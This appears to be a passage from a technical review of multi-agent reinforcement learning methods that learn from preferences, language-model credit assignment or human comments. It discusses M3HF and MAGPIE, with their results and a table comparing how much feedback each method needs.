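The researchers also flipped some rankings at random to see how many errors the method could tolerate. In the switch task, four rankings per pair, each 80% accurate, were enough to reach the best return. If errors are independent, four such rankings have a correct majority 82% of the time, a tie 15% of the time and a wrong majority 3% of the time. But a real language model may repeat the same mistake every time, in which case asking again won't help.

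This method doesn't need a person to judge anything, but somebody has to describe the task. For the rescue, the person who wrote the prompt explained which rubble blocked which route and that the medic should go first to people it could already reach. That person had therefore already done part of the credit assignment.

### Comments in place of verdicts

A comment can say who should change and how. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, ask a person for comments at most five times during training. Each round works as follows:

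1. The agents train for 5,000 episodes, and the person watches a video of the result.
2. The person comments, for example that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion.
3. A language model works out which agents the comment concerns and turns it into a reward by filling in a template. Here the red chef loses reward in proportion to its distance from the onion.
4. The program adds this reward to the agent's existing ones and reduces the weight of the older comments.
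5. After more training, the program raises the new reward's weight if the agents have improved at the original task, and lowers it otherwise.

The last step requires a task score as well as comments. The method was tested in a kitchen game where three chefs earn 200 points for delivering the right salad. In one divided kitchen, the full method averaged 102.7. It averaged 68.7 without the weight adjustment, 45.3 when it also didn't sort comments by agent, and 43.1 with a single comment at the start. The same learning algorithm without comments reached 27.4.

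Wang and colleagues also compared M3HF with three sets of hand-written rewards, the best of which reached 94.9. In that comparison, M3HF's score in the same kitchen is 164.8 instead of 102.7, so the size of its advantage is unclear.

They then tried comments that wrongly described the job as finished, with nothing for the chefs to improve. The chefs ended up only slightly worse than with no comments. Comments from Gemini 1.5 Pro, another 2024 model, helped little because their advice, such as to improve coordination, was too vague. Newer models may do better.

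### A judge for each agent

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue that people find it too demanding to judge a whole team, especially when the agents have different jobs. In their method, MAGPIE, each agent has its own teacher, who compares short segments of play and picks the one in which that agent contributes more. MAGPIE fits a reward function to each teacher's choices, adds these functions together and trains the team on the sum.

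They prove that a joint policy maximising this sum is a Nash equilibrium, but under strong assumptions. A teacher must prefer a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change raises the whole team's expected reward, which means the teacher has already solved the credit problem. The guarantee is also weak for a team with a shared goal. If a careful robot and a careless one together scored 3 instead of 7, it would also be an equilibrium for both robots to be careless, with a score of 4.

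In three small simulated tasks, MAGPIE did about as well as a standard method given the true reward, though it was slightly behind in Spread. It also matched that method on a simulated three-stage phone production line. However, the teachers were hand-written rules that measured things like distance to a target and collisions, so the designers still had to say in numbers what each agent should do. Mu and colleagues compared MAGPIE only with the method that had the true reward, so the experiments don't show whether separate teachers work better than team verdicts.

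### The judge's workload

The methods ask for very different kinds and amounts of guidance:

| Method | Guidance | Amount in the experiments | Source in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based learning with varied data | Which of two runs each agent prefers | 9,600 pairs for the kitchen, 384,000 for each other task | True rewards |
| O-MAPL | Which of two team runs is better | 1,000 or 2,000 pairs per task | A rule or GPT-4o |
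| Language-model credit assignment | A description of the task and roles | 1,000 to 4,400 ranked pairs of states | Language models or a hand-written rule |
| M3HF | Comments on videos, and a task score | At most five rounds | People, with some tests of artificial comments |
| MAGPIE | Which of two short segments is better for one agent | 300 pairs per agent in each feedback session | Hand-written rules |

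Only M3HF learned from people. One MAGPIE feedback session for a team of three involves 900 comparisons, which would take a person two and a half hours at ten seconds each.

A designer can also learn about individual agents from team verdicts by choosing which runs the judge compares. If two runs differ only in one robot's policy, a judge who compares them as wholes is in effect judging that robot. Judging twenty robots this way would take at least twenty comparisons, each repeated often enough to average out luck. Mu and colleagues' theoretical procedure compares runs of this kind, but the version they tested draws its pairs from the agents' recent runs.
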